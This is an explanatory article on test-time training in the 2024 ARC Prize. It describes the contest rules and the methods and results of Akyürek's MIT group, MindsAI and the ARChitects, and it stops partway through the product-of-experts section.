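# Test-time training in ARC Prize 2024: Akyürek et al., MindsAI and the ARChitects

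## What did the 2024 contest ask, and what is test-time training?

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a collection of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a contest on these puzzles with a prize fund of more than $1 million, on the competition site Kaggle. Over about five months, the best score on the hidden puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%. The leading entries used a method called test-time training, briefly retraining a small language model on the examples from the puzzles it was about to answer. The best-known results with this method came from two Kaggle teams, MindsAI and the ARChitects, and a group at MIT around Ekin Akyürek.

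### The tasks and the scoring rule

A task is a puzzle made up of a few demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output, and one or more test inputs whose outputs the solver must produce. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells and use up to ten colours. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) report two to seven demonstration pairs and one to three test inputs per task.

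*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) shows an easy ARC task with three demonstration pairs. The inputs are grids with a few scattered coloured pixels. In the outputs, every red pixel has four yellow pixels at its corners, every blue pixel has four orange pixels at its sides, and cyan and magenta pixels are unchanged. No text accompanies the grids. The solver has to work out the rule from the pairs and draw the output for a new input grid.

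An output must match the answer exactly, so a 30×30 grid with 899 of its 900 cells correct scores zero. This particularly hurts language models, which can find the right rule and still get a cell or two wrong. The solver may submit two attempts for each test input and scores if either is right (pass@2). According to the rules that the entrant Guillermo Barbadillo copied into the project notes *Business Understanding*, Kaggle averaged scores over test outputs, so a solver could earn credit for part of a task. In most of their experiments, however, Akyürek and colleagues give credit for a task only if every test output is correct.

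Chollet published 400 training tasks, which are the easiest, and 400 harder tasks that form the public evaluation set. Solutions to these public tasks are on GitHub, where language-model developers collect training data, so a good score on them may partly reflect memorisation. For the contest, Kaggle used the private evaluation set, which holds 100 tasks that nobody outside the organisation sees. The organisers use another 100 unpublished tasks, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, whose owners could in principle record the tasks.

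### Two leaderboards

Kaggle entrants submitted a program that had to solve the tasks on its own. Under the rules ARC Prize (2024) described a day after the launch, the program could run for up to 12 hours on one P100, an Nvidia graphics processor, with no internet connection. That allowed an average of 7.2 minutes for each of the 100 tasks, including any retraining during the run. Training done beforehand did not count towards the limit. Without the internet, entrants could not call GPT-4 or Claude and had to upload a model small enough for the machine. The organisers' reason for limiting computing power was that brute-force search would solve the tasks given enough of it, and that intelligence, as Chollet defines it, is a matter of efficiency.

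*The LLM ARChitect*, the winning team's paper, describes using Kaggle's two Nvidia T4 processors instead of the P100. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann gave half the hidden tasks to each processor and ran the halves in parallel, which doubled the allowance to 14.4 minutes of one processor's time per task. ARC Prize's documentation for the 2026 contest lists a pair of T4s and a single P100 as alternatives, so entrants in 2024 could probably choose between them too.

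A second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, was for people who wanted to use large commercial models. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* allowed internet access and unlimited computing power, but capped spending and offered no prizes. The two entries leading it when the 2024 contest closed used quite different methods. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that Jeremy Berman had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 Python functions per task, tested them on the demonstration pairs, and used the best to generate new ones. The other entry, whose 47.5% score is usually credited to Akyürek's group, combined that group's test-time training with a program-writing model by a Cornell-led team. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the Cornell-led team's model.

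| Entry | Leaderboard | Hidden tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | Kaggle | private | 55.5% |
| The ARChitects | Kaggle | private | 53.5% |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | Kaggle | private | 40% |
| alijs | Kaggle | private | 40% |
| Jeremy Berman | ARC-AGI-Pub | semi-private | 53.6% |
| Akyürek's group with the Cornell-led team | ARC-AGI-Pub | semi-private | 47.5% |

The ARChitects took first prize. MindsAI scored higher but did not publish its code, so ARC Prize (2024) ruled the team ineligible when announcing the results. The official results omit two higher scores. Cole and Osman, who were members of MindsAI, report a best private-set score of 58% in 2024, and Franzen and colleagues reached 56.5% with a run that finished after the deadline.

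### How far to trust the scores

A hundred tasks are too few to rank MindsAI above the ARChitects with confidence. If the tasks are treated as a random sample of those Chollet might have written, a score of about 54% has a standard error of √(0.54 × 0.46 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and MindsAI led by only two. Both teams faced the same tasks, so an easy or hard draw would have moved their scores together, but the lead could still be luck. It is a net difference of two tasks, and even if the systems disagreed on only those two, there would be a 50% chance of one system solving both and the other neither if each were equally likely to solve either task. The 13.5-point gap between the ARChitects and the next prizewinner is much harder to attribute to luck.

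A subtler problem is that entrants could use their scores to fit their systems to the private set. Its 100 tasks stayed secret, but anyone who tries many variants and keeps the one that scores best is fitting the system to those tasks, if only weakly. The set has not changed since 2019, and ARC Prize put the number of attempts at it on the order of 10,000 (a loose figure, since 2024 alone brought 17,789 entries). Barbadillo describes doing roughly this in *Solution Summary*. Kaggle allowed 30 hours of GPU time a week for experiments, but also three submissions a day of up to 12 hours each, so the most practical way to measure test-time training was to submit and look at the score. Franzen and colleagues likewise adjusted one search setting because a different value did better on Kaggle than on the public tasks. Nobody has measured how much this inflated the results.

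The teams in the first Kaggle contest, in 2020, together solved 49% of the private set, all using some form of brute-force search through combinations of simple grid operations. The organisers concluded that a large share of the tasks reveal little about general intelligence. The 49% pools many entries, and no single 2020 program came near it, so it is not a fair baseline for the 2024 systems. A system that scores 53.5% may have solved as few as four or five tasks that every 2020 entry missed, though the number could be much larger.

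Scores from different sets are also hard to compare. The program that won in 2020 scores 39% on the public evaluation set and 17% on the semi-private one. The joint MIT and Cornell entry scored 62.8% on the public set and 47.5% on the semi-private one. But an entry by Ryan Greenblatt, which had GPT-4o write programs, scored 42% and 43%, so no fixed adjustment converts one set's scores into another's. Berman's 53.6% and the ARChitects' 53.5% come from different tasks and vastly different budgets, so they aren't directly comparable even though they are nearly equal.

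### Transduction, program synthesis and test-time training

Berman and Greenblatt used program synthesis, also called induction. They looked for a program that turns every demonstration input into its output, then ran it on the test input. The alternative is transduction, in which a model reads the demonstration pairs and the test input and predicts the output grid cell by cell, without stating a rule.

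Li and colleagues compared the two approaches by fine-tuning the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model for each, on the same synthetic tasks. Most tasks solved by one approach were not solved by the other. This split persisted when they retrained with different random seeds, so it was not an accident of training. Programs did better on tasks that required precise computation or combined several concepts, while direct prediction did better on fuzzier perceptual tasks. The two can be combined by using a program if one fits all the demonstration pairs and falling back on direct prediction otherwise. In one comparison on the public evaluation set, programs alone solved 18.8% of tasks, direct prediction alone 15.3%, and the two together 26.5%.

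Programs come first in that order because they can be checked against the example pairs. The check is a good one, since only about 9% of the programs that fit every pair in Li and colleagues' experiments were wrong about the test input. A transductive model always produces some grid, and the grid doesn't show whether the model's implicit rule would have reproduced the examples. Test-time training uses the known outputs as training data rather than as a check.

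In the formulation of Akyürek and colleagues, a model starts with parameters θ₀. For a given task one builds a small temporary dataset D out of its demonstration pairs, and chooses a loss L, which is large when the model gives low probability to the correct output. Training then looks for new parameters

θ′ = arg min Σ L(p; θ), summed over the training examples p in D,

and the model answers the test input with θ′. Afterwards the solver discards θ′ and returns to θ₀ for the next task. Read literally, the formula makes the starting point irrelevant. In practice the training consists of a small number of steps from θ₀, far too few to teach a model from nothing, and so a great deal depends on what θ₀ already contains.

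The name "test-time training" comes from computer vision. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted image classifiers to cope with pictures unlike their training data, such as noisy or blurred ones. At test time they had one picture and no label, so they rotated the picture by multiples of 90 degrees and trained the network to predict the angle instead. After ten such training steps, the network classified the picture, and they discarded the updated parameters. On a set of video frames, this raised average accuracy to 45.2%, from 42.4% for a network with the same training but no update at test time.

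An ARC task is much better material for test-time training than an unlabelled photograph, because it comes with several demonstration pairs, each showing an input and its correct output. The gains are correspondingly larger. For one of Barbadillo's models, test-time training raised the number of hidden tasks solved from 11 to 33. Without it, the model had the same pairs in its prompt but was not trained on them.

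### The shared recipe

The main entries built on test-time training follow the same four steps, partly because MindsAI had discussed its method in interviews. MindsAI won a 2023 ARC contest with a version of the method, and Barbadillo reconstructed the essentials from those interviews.

Preliminary fine-tuning happens before the contest clock starts. The team trains a language model on a large set of ARC-like puzzles, many of them computer-generated, until it can handle the grid format and the common kinds of rule. The short update depends on the resulting parameters, θ₀.

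Next, the program turns each hidden task into practice tasks. It hides the output of one demonstration pair and has the model predict it from the remaining pairs. This leave-one-out practice task has the same form as the real question, but its answer is known. The program then creates more practice tasks through augmentation, which applies a reversible change to the whole task, such as a rotation, a reflection or a recolouring. For example, if the rule is that loose blocks fall to the bottom of the grid, a quarter turn of every grid gives a different but consistent puzzle in which the blocks all slide to one side.

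A task with three demonstration pairs yields three practice tasks, each made by hiding the output of a different pair. Four rotations, each with or without a mirror flip, give eight versions of each practice task, or 24 in all. The two pairs that remain visible can appear in either order, which doubles the count to 48. Recolouring adds far more versions, since the ten colours can be rearranged in 10! ways, or about 3.6 million. The count also rises steeply with the number of pairs. Before recolouring, four pairs give 4 × 8 × 6 = 192 practice tasks, and five give 960.

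These numbers make the method look somewhat better than it is. All 48 practice tasks are made from the same three examples, so they add variety but no new evidence about the rule. Each also shows the model one fewer pair than the real question does. If blue pixels occurred in only one of the pairs in Cole and Osman's puzzle, hiding that pair's output would leave a practice task that nobody could solve by reasoning.

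In the third step, the model trains briefly on this material. MindsAI updated all the parameters, while the ARChitects and Akyürek's group trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, and left the main weights fixed. Akyürek's group followed the reset in the formal definition by training a separate adapter for each task. The ARChitects were short of time, so they trained on all the tasks in each half of the hidden set together.

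Finally, the model answers the test input several times under different augmentations. The program reverses each augmentation, for example by turning a rotated answer back to its original orientation, so that the candidates can be compared, and then picks two to submit. MindsAI and Akyürek's group chose them by voting. The ARChitects instead had the model score every candidate under several augmentations and multiplied the probabilities, a method called a product of experts. Cole and Osman explain that voting should work because there are many possible wrong answers but only one right one, so a reasonably competent model's mistakes tend to differ while its correct answers match.

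## How does the method of Akyürek et al. work, and what did its experiments show?

Akyürek's group tested its method by removing one component at a time and counting how many fewer puzzles it solved. The group released the work in November 2024 as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*. For the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), it changed the end of the title to "Few-Shot Learning", which means learning a task from a handful of examples. The 2025 version adds two authors, a score on the semi-private evaluation set and experiments on language tasks, and it corrects an important baseline.

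### Building the practice tasks

The group used Meta's Llama 3 models with one, three and eight billion parameters (1B, 3B and 8B). The models received each grid as text, with a digit for each colour. For preliminary fine-tuning, the group generated about 600,000 synthetic tasks, largely with Re-ARC, Michael Hodel's collection of programs. Each program produces new pairs that follow the rule of one of the 400 public training tasks.

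At test time, the program has K demonstration pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K), for each task. It makes K leave-one-out practice tasks,

d_j = (all pairs except pair j, then x_j, then y_j), for j = 1, …, K,

with y_j as the output to predict. The simpler alternative is to train on direct pairs (x_j, y_j), where the model sees an input grid and must produce its output with no examples to go by. Direct pairs are shorter and so cheaper to train on. But nothing in the prompt reveals the rule, so the model can only improve by storing the rule in its parameters. Leave-one-out practice trains the skill that the test requires, which is working out a rule from the pairs in the prompt.

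The program then applies augmentations. It rotates and reflects grids, shifts them by up to four cells, doubles their height or width, and attaches a grid's mirror image to its side. It also shuffles the colours and the order of the pairs. To save time, Akyürek and colleagues keep at most 250 practice tasks per puzzle. That limit matters most for puzzles with five or more pairs, which yield far more than 250 even before recolouring.

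### Three ways to compute the loss

Write ℓ(y | c) for the loss on a grid y when the model has read the text c. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y, so it is small when the model expects y. Suppose a practice task has m visible pairs and a hidden pair (x\*, y\*). The obvious choice is to train only on the hidden output:

L_test = ℓ(y\* | x₁, y₁, …, x_m, y_m, x\*).

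The visible outputs can also serve as training targets, because a language model reads from left to right and can predict each one from the pairs before it:

L_outputs = L_test + Σ ℓ(y_k | x₁, y₁, …, x_k).

On ARC this sum starts at k = 2, since nobody can infer a rule before seeing at least one complete pair. A third version also trains the model to predict the input grids:

L_all = L_outputs + Σ ℓ(x_k | x₁, y₁, …, y_{k−1}).

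Akyürek and colleagues chose L_outputs, which gets more training signal from the same text, although the additional predictions are harder. If a puzzle has three pairs, each practice task shows two, and the model must predict the output of one of those two after seeing only one example.

### One adapter per puzzle

Akyürek and colleagues train a separate LoRA adapter for each puzzle. The adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + (α/r)BA, and training changes only the thin matrices A and B, whose shorter dimension is the rank r. The group set r to 128 and α to 16. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in the 8B model has about 16.8 million entries, while its A and B have about one million in total.

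Training makes two passes over the practice tasks, in batches of one or two, so a puzzle with the full 250 practice tasks gets between 250 and 500 updates. Training and answering take about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on an Nvidia A100. That is just within Kaggle's time limit, but the A100 is much faster than Kaggle's processor. In the November version, Akyürek and colleagues gave this as the reason they could not enter the 8B model in the main contest. In MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning*, Akyürek estimates that an answer that usually takes less than a minute might take five or ten minutes with test-time training, and recommends it only for very hard problems.

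### Voting in two stages

To get several candidate answers, Akyürek et al. have the model give its most probable answer to several versions of the puzzle: the original, two rotations, two mirror flips and a transposition (a flip along the diagonal), each with the demonstration pairs in two different orders. The usual method is to sample answers at random, but random choices can spoil a grid that has to be correct in every cell.

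The program first votes within each transformation and keeps the three most frequent answers. Two orderings can give at most two different answers, so it fills the remaining places with grids built from the most common version of each row or each column. It then pools the candidates from all the transformations and submits the two most frequent. This favours an answer that appears under several transformations over one that appears twice under the same transformation.

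### What each ingredient contributes

Akyürek and colleagues ran their ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) with the 1B model on 80 tasks from the public evaluation set. They chose 20 from each of four difficulty levels that Solim LeGris and colleagues had defined in a study of human solvers.

| Version of the 1B system | Tasks solved, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Preliminary fine-tuning only | 5 |
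| Full method | 29 |
| No loss on the visible outputs | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 22 |
| Direct pairs instead of leave-one-out tasks | 18 |
| No augmentation | 13 |

The 1B model's main gain was from 5 tasks solved to 29, or from 6% to 36%, a roughly sixfold increase. The paper's text gives this gain as "5% → 29%", but those figures are task counts. The chart's axis is labelled "Tasks Solved", and the relative losses in the text only work for counts, since losing 11 of 29 tasks is a 38% drop and losing 16 is a 55% drop.

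Removing augmentation caused the largest loss, 16 tasks. Without it, a puzzle with three pairs yields only six practice tasks, because any of the three pairs can be hidden and the other two can appear in either order. The model then also gets far fewer updates, unless the group made more passes to compensate, which it does not report doing. Some of the loss may therefore come from less training rather than less varied material. With direct pairs, the model solved 11 fewer tasks, which supports the idea that it mainly needs practice at using examples.

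The model solved seven fewer tasks when the tasks shared one adapter. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that because all ARC puzzles look alike, a shared adapter has trouble telling them apart, and the updates for different rules conflict. The three-task gain from training on the visible outputs could easily be luck. Even if the two versions disagreed on only those three tasks, all three would favour the same version by chance one time in four. The paper has no standard errors for ARC, although Akyürek and colleagues promised them in the November version.

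Voting also helped. After test-time training, the 1B model solved 22 tasks when it answered the untransformed puzzle with the example pairs in two orders. One round of voting over all the answers raised this to 27, and two-stage voting to 29. A perfect selector, one that picked the right answer whenever the model had produced it, would have reached 32, so better selection could have added at most three tasks. Test-time training accounts for at least 17 of the 24 extra tasks, since the model solved 22 without voting.

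The starting model made a large difference, but its score before test-time training was a poor guide to its score afterwards. With no preliminary fine-tuning, test-time training took the 1B model from zero to only nine tasks. The group also tried adding synthetic tasks to the fine-tuning data, using 6,426 generator programs written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Models fine-tuned with and without these tasks both solved five tasks before test-time training, but afterwards the model with them solved 24 and the model without them 29. A model fine-tuned with the generated tasks but without geometric transformations also started at five and reached 20. Some of the generated tasks had no discernible rule, and the group left all the generated tasks out of its final models.

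Larger models gained less in relative terms. The 3B model went from 11 solved tasks to 29, the same final score as the 1B model, and the 8B model went from 14 to 36. The sixfold improvement in the paper's abstract applies only to the 1B model, and the other two improved about 2.6-fold. Model size still mattered after test-time training, since the 8B model solved seven more tasks than either of the smaller models.

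### Results on all 400 public tasks

On the full public evaluation set, the group's 8B model scored 18.3% without test-time training and 47.1% with it. The higher score also reflects the use of the transformed versions and the voting, so the 28.8-point gain is not due to training alone. Akyürek and colleagues gave the starting score as 39.3% in the text of the November version, but that was another system's result. The 2025 text has 18.3%, as the results table always did.

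Li and colleagues' system, BARC, scored the 39.3% using its grid-predicting model without its program writer. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data that Li's team released as 400,000 additional ARC-like tasks. BARC already had a simpler form of test-time training, with fewer augmentations and no separate adapter for each puzzle. Akyürek's group applied its own procedure to BARC's grid-predicting model, then combined the results with BARC's program writer.

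| Grid-predicting model | Test-time training | Without programs | With BARC's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek's 8B | none | 18.3% | – |
| Akyürek's 8B | Akyürek's | 47.1% | 58.5% |
| BARC's 8B | BARC's | 39.3% | 54.4% |
| BARC's 8B | Akyürek's | 53.0% | 61.9% or 62.8% |

The two BARC rows are the best evidence that the details of the procedure matter. With the same fine-tuned model, Akyürek's version of test-time training and voting scored 13.7 points higher than BARC's. The starting model also mattered. Under the same procedure, BARC's model scored six points higher than the Akyürek group's own, which may be because BARC's tasks were more varied. Akyürek's group had more synthetic tasks, but most were new examples of the same 400 rules. BARC's model was also built on Llama 3.1 rather than Llama 3, which may explain part of the difference.

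The paper gives two scores for the best combination. The score is 61.9% in the abstract and text, as it was in the November version, but 62.8% in the 2025 results table and on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The higher score probably comes from a later run. The difference is fewer than four of the 400 tasks, and both scores are just above the human average of 60.2% reported by LeGris and colleagues. But the best human score in that study was 97.8%, and without the program writer the system scored well below the human average.

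Test-time training also increased the overlap between the tasks solved by direct prediction and those solved by program synthesis. In Li and colleagues' original work, the grid-predicting model solved 42.2% of the tasks that the program-writing model could solve. With Akyürek's procedure, it solved 73.5% of them. Akyürek and colleagues take this to mean that the trained model learns systematic patterns similar to those that programs capture. That may be right, but some of the increase was to be expected, because a model that solves more tasks overall will tend to solve more of any subset. With more overlap, adding program synthesis raised the result with Akyürek's procedure by only nine or ten points, compared with 15.1 points for BARC's own result.

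### The lower score on the semi-private set

The combined system scored 47.5% on the semi-private set, about 15 points below its public score. Chollet and colleagues treat a gap of more than ten points between the two sets as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a system is too closely adapted to the public tasks. By that rule the combined system was overfit, while Jeremy Berman's entry, with a gap of five points, was not. The 15-point gap is nearly three times its standard error of about 5.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

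Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the semi-private tasks may differ more from the training material than the public tasks do. They also acknowledge two weaknesses that would inflate the public score. They chose the learning rate and the number of passes using the 80 development tasks, which are part of the public set, and Llama 3 may have seen the public tasks during its original training. Neither weakness seems large enough to explain the 15-point gap. The 80 tasks are only a fifth of the public set, and tuning a few settings on them causes little overfitting. Llama solved none of the 80 tasks before fine-tuning, so it had evidently not memorised the answers in a form it could repeat. A difference between the two sets remains plausible, although not every entry scored lower on the semi-private set.

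The group has no semi-private score for test-time training without BARC's program writer. The result that best isolates test-time training is 53.0%, on the public set.

### A test outside ARC

ARC suits this method unusually well because rotating or recolouring a grid puzzle produces more training data. To test the method without that help, the group used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly text-based tasks such as ordering adjectives, closing brackets and evaluating logical expressions. For each task, the model got ten examples, and the group tested it on the remaining questions, usually 240. The group used Llama 3.1 8B with no preliminary fine-tuning, and made the practice tasks only by hiding one example and shuffling the rest. Training took 40 updates per task with adapters of rank 64, and the whole benchmark took about 15 minutes on one A100.

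With no examples, the model averaged 40.9%. Putting the ten examples in the prompt raised this to 50.5%, and test-time training on the same examples raised it to 57.8%. These are averages over five random choices of examples, with standard errors of about 0.2 points, so the 7.3-point gain is too large to be noise. Training on leave-one-out tasks again beat training on direct pairs, which reached only 51.5%. Training on all the outputs also did better than training on the hidden output alone (54.4%) or on inputs and outputs together (55.9%). This supports training on all the outputs more firmly than the three-task difference on ARC does.

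The gains were very uneven across tasks. Accuracy changed by less than two points on 13 of the 27 tasks, and two tasks account for more than half of the total gain. In Dyck Languages, where the model has to close a sequence of brackets correctly, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 68.8%. In Temporal Sequences it rose from 37.0% to 99.3%, but the model had scored 93.2% there with no examples, so most of that improvement only undid the harm caused by the examples in the prompt. The average gain on the other 25 tasks is 3.3 points.

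A shared adapter helped here, raising the average to 59.8%. The instructions distinguish the tasks clearly, and some tasks are closely related. On logic puzzles with three objects, for instance, a shared adapter scored 83.4% and a separate one 69.8%, presumably because the shared adapter also learned from the versions with five and seven objects. But a shared adapter learns from 270 examples across the benchmark rather than ten, so the comparison does not show that sharing is better for a system that receives one new task at a time.

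The score on Boolean Expressions, where the model must decide whether a logical expression is true, fell from 85.7% to about 80%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that test-time training helps most with structured patterns and least with step-by-step calculation, which their models had to do without writing out intermediate steps. Multi-step arithmetic, where scores stayed below 3% with or without the training, fits this explanation. The large gains on Ruin Names (recognising humorous misspellings, up 21 points) and Movie Recommendation (up 17) fit it less well, since neither humour nor taste in films follows a clear rule.

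## How did MindsAI and the ARChitects build their entries?

MindsAI brought test-time training to ARC with its winning entry in the 2023 ARCathon contest. The ARChitects adopted the idea in 2024. Their main additions concern how the program finds candidate answers after training and how it picks two of them.

### MindsAI's model and its training

MindsAI used LongT5, which has an encoder that reads the whole puzzle and a decoder that then writes the output grid. In the encoder, every cell can draw on every other, whether it comes earlier or later in the text. Llama and most other language models read only from left to right, so they process each input grid before they reach its output. Cole and Osman found LongT5's design substantially better than left-to-right models of similar size, but they give no figures and could not separate the effect of reading in both directions from that of having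 an encoder and a decoder.

For preliminary fine-tuning, the team mixed ARC-like puzzles with language and programming exercises. The programming exercises helped more on ARC than the language ones, perhaps because code forces a model to keep track of details it cannot have memorised. For the 2025 contest, the team used CodeT5, a family of models pretrained on code and the basis of MindsAI's *arc-codet5-small*. Some of the ARC-like puzzles came from generators that string together simple grid operations. Training the model both to name the operations and to draw the output worked better than training it on either task alone.

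MindsAI's system is transductive, despite the operation names, meaning that it predicts the output grid directly. The team also tried having the model write code for each puzzle's rule, but this did worse in early trials.

Test-time training follows the usual procedure and updates all the model's parameters. Cole and Osman chose full updates over an adapter for simplicity and reliability, but they don't report comparing the two. Barbadillo tried both in preliminary fine-tuning and found no significant gain from training the full model, according to *Solution Summary*.

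The model already has the demonstration pairs in its prompt, but Cole and Osman say training still helps, mainly because a solver can commit too early to the wrong reading of a puzzle. In one of their examples, the rule is to pick the colour of the line that crosses no other line. If that line is also the thinnest in the first few pairs, a solver may choose by thickness and overlook the crossings. Training on the practice tasks penalises the wrong guess and changes how the model processes the puzzle from the start. Cole and Osman also expect training to reduce errors of a cell or two when the model has the right rule. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't test either experimentally.

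### MindsAI's results on the private set

MindsAI generated answers with beam search. This method keeps several partial grids, extends each one, and retains the most probable results, rather than committing to the most probable next cell. A cell that looks unlikely at first can therefore be kept until later cells make it more plausible. The team combined beam search with AIRV ("augment, inference, reverse augmentation and vote"), its name for voting over answers to rotated and flipped versions of the task. Beam search alone cannot supply these votes, because its candidates for any one version of a task are all different.

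Cole and Osman tested three sizes of LongT5 on the 100 private tasks.

| LongT5 model | Preliminary training data | Prediction alone | With AIRV | With AIRV and test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | about 10% | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Base | all | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Large | about 10% | 10 | 18 | 26 |

AIRV multiplied the base model's score by 2.6, and test-time training then tripled the result. The abstract gives these as boosts of "260%" and "300%", but the increases are 160% and 200%. Test-time training accounts for 26 of the 34 additional tasks solved.

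The base model differs from the other two in both size and training data, so only the small and large models are directly comparable. The large one did better in every column. The base model is between them in size, and without test-time training its scores were too, so ten times the data brought no visible benefit. With test-time training, it solved far more tasks than either. Cole and Osman conclude that extensive preliminary training helps mainly through test-time training. This fits the finding of Akyürek's group that models with equal scores before test-time training can score very differently after it.

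The time limit could also have limited the large model's gains, because it trains more slowly and may have had fewer updates. Training speed would not explain why the small model, the fastest of the three, gained only seven tasks, but its size might. Training a base model on a tenth of the data would have helped settle the question, but Cole and Osman do not report doing this.

The results also contradict a claim in Chollet and colleagues' contest report that no transductive system without test-time training had scored above 11%. With voting but no test-time training, the base model scored 13% on the private set and the large model scored 18%. The large model scored 10% with neither, so the claim may hold for systems that don't use voting. The organisers may not have known about these runs.

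MindsAI's test-time techniques raised the test-set score of a model trained on RE-ARC from about 1% to 23%, according to a remark from an interview with the team that Barbadillo quotes in the project notes *Iteration 4. Test time fine-tuning* (2024). The fully trained base model went from 5% to 39%, which again suggests that broader training data matters, although the two models may have differed in other ways.

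None of these figures applies to the contest entry. Cole and Osman state a limit of two hours on one P100, a sixth of what the 2024 contest allowed. MindsAI's official contest score is 55.5%. The 58% that Cole and Osman report came from a version with "more optimizations and extended ARC training". They do not break down the gains from those changes, so nobody outside the team can tell what raised MindsAI's score from 39% to the high fifties.

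### Two versions of the ARChitects' system

The ARChitects described their contest entry in 2024. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) then presented a revised system with more thorough experiments. Both versions use Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, but differ in most other respects.

| | Contest entry, 2024 | Revised system, 2025 |
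|---|---|---|
| Preliminary fine-tuning | RE-ARC, public evaluation set, ConceptARC | RE-ARC only |
| Test-time training | one adapter for half the hidden tasks, rank 64, four passes | one adapter per task, rank 32, 64 updates |
| Search cutoff | up to 20% | 9% |
| Score | 53.5% (private set) | 71.6% (public evaluation set) |

Training on the public evaluation tasks made sense in the contest, because entries were tested on the private tasks. For the 2025 paper, the team had to exclude the public evaluation tasks from training to get a fair score on them. It also left out ConceptARC, a separate collection of ARC-like puzzles, and every other source that might contain puzzles resembling the evaluation tasks. The revised system scored 73.3% on ConceptARC with the same settings, so its success is not confined to the original puzzles.

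The 18-point difference between the two scores can't be read as an improvement of that size, because the team has published no private score for the revised system and the contest system also did much better on public tasks. Franzen and colleagues trained one variant on 300 of the public evaluation tasks and tested it on the other 100, where it scored 72.5%. That is 19 points above the winning entry's private score, even though the winning model had trained on all 400 public tasks. The gap may arise partly because the private tasks are harder or because the 300 training tasks share ideas with the other 100. Kaggle's time limit also forced compromises, such as the shared adapter. Training separately on each task raised the score slightly, but the team judged that it took too long.

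The late run that scored 56.5% used a model trained on 200,000 additional synthetic tasks from Li and colleagues' collection. Barbadillo also tried data from Li's team but saw no significant improvement.

In both of the ARChitects' papers, the model predicts grids directly, and the system never searches for a program that expresses a task's rule. The papers therefore do not support Chollet and colleagues' contest report, which describes the entry as a combination of transduction and program synthesis. Barbadillo's entry did combine the two approaches, running the winning program search from 2020 in the background and submitting the first answer from each system.

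### A vocabulary of 64 tokens

Language models handle text in units called tokens, and a standard vocabulary has tokens for some two- and three-digit numbers. A row of ten cells, written as digits, might then become four tokens in one grid and six in another, which hides how the cells line up. The ARChitects cut the vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64, with exactly one for each colour. Another 48 are meaningless letters that the program puts at the start of every task, and the rest mark things such as line breaks, inputs and outputs. The letters slightly improved the results, and Franzen and colleagues suspect that the model learns to use them as working space.

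As in Akyürek's method, the loss covers every output except the first. In the revised system, test-time training restarts from the fine-tuned model for each task and makes 64 updates, each on one augmented version of the task. Akyürek's method makes up to 500 updates. Changing the training settings made little difference.

### Searching for candidates

The model writes a grid one token at a time, and the probability of the whole grid is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to red in the first cell and 0.4 to blue. Three grids start with red, each with a probability of 0.2, and one starts with blue and has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, starts with red and ends with a grid half as probable as the best one. Random sampling can find the best grid but wastes computation drawing the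 same grids again. If the correct grid has a probability of 10%, it takes 22 samples to have a 90% chance of drawing it.

The ARChitects used a depth-first search instead. The program extends one partial grid at a time, multiplying the token probabilities as it goes. When the product falls below the cutoff, it abandons that branch and returns to the last point where it could try another token. The search cannot miss a grid above the cutoff, because adding tokens never raises the product. The probabilities of different complete grids add up to at most 100%, so at most 11 grids can meet a 9% cutoff. All four grids in the example above would meet it.

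The program repeats the search on 16 augmented views of the task. Each of the eight combinations of rotation and reflection appears twice, with different random colours and orders of the pairs. To save time, the program first tries the best grid from earlier views, which the model can score in a single pass rather than token by token.

Franzen and colleagues compared the methods on all 400 public evaluation tasks, using 16 views and one Nvidia RTX 4090.

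| Method | Tasks with the correct answer among the candidates | Candidates per task | Time to generate them | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 70.8% | 6.7 | 9 h 39 min | 7.0 GB |
| Random sampling, four per view | 77.3% | 17.6 | 39 h 47 min | 7.0 GB |
| Beam search, four beams | 79.0% | 34.7 | 37 h 36 min | 14.0 GB |
| Depth-first search, 9% cutoff | 76.0% | 9.3 | 9 h 32 min | 7.3 GB |
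| Depth-first search, 0.5% cutoff | 83.5% | 84.7 | 80 h 56 min | 7.3 GB |

With the 9% cutoff, the search took about as long as greedy decoding and a quarter as long as sampling or beam search. It found slightly fewer correct answers than sampling or beam search, but far fewer wrong ones. It needs little memory because it follows one branch at a time, while beam search holds four. The time advantage over beam search is less certain, since beam search ran on different software that lacked some optimisations.

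### Choosing with a product of experts

The program now has about nine candidates per task and can submit two. It creates 16 new views of the task and has the model compute the probability of every candidate under each. Write P_j(s) for the probability of candidate s under view j, with the task and the candidate transformed in the same way. With m views, the score is

score(s) = P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × P_m(s).

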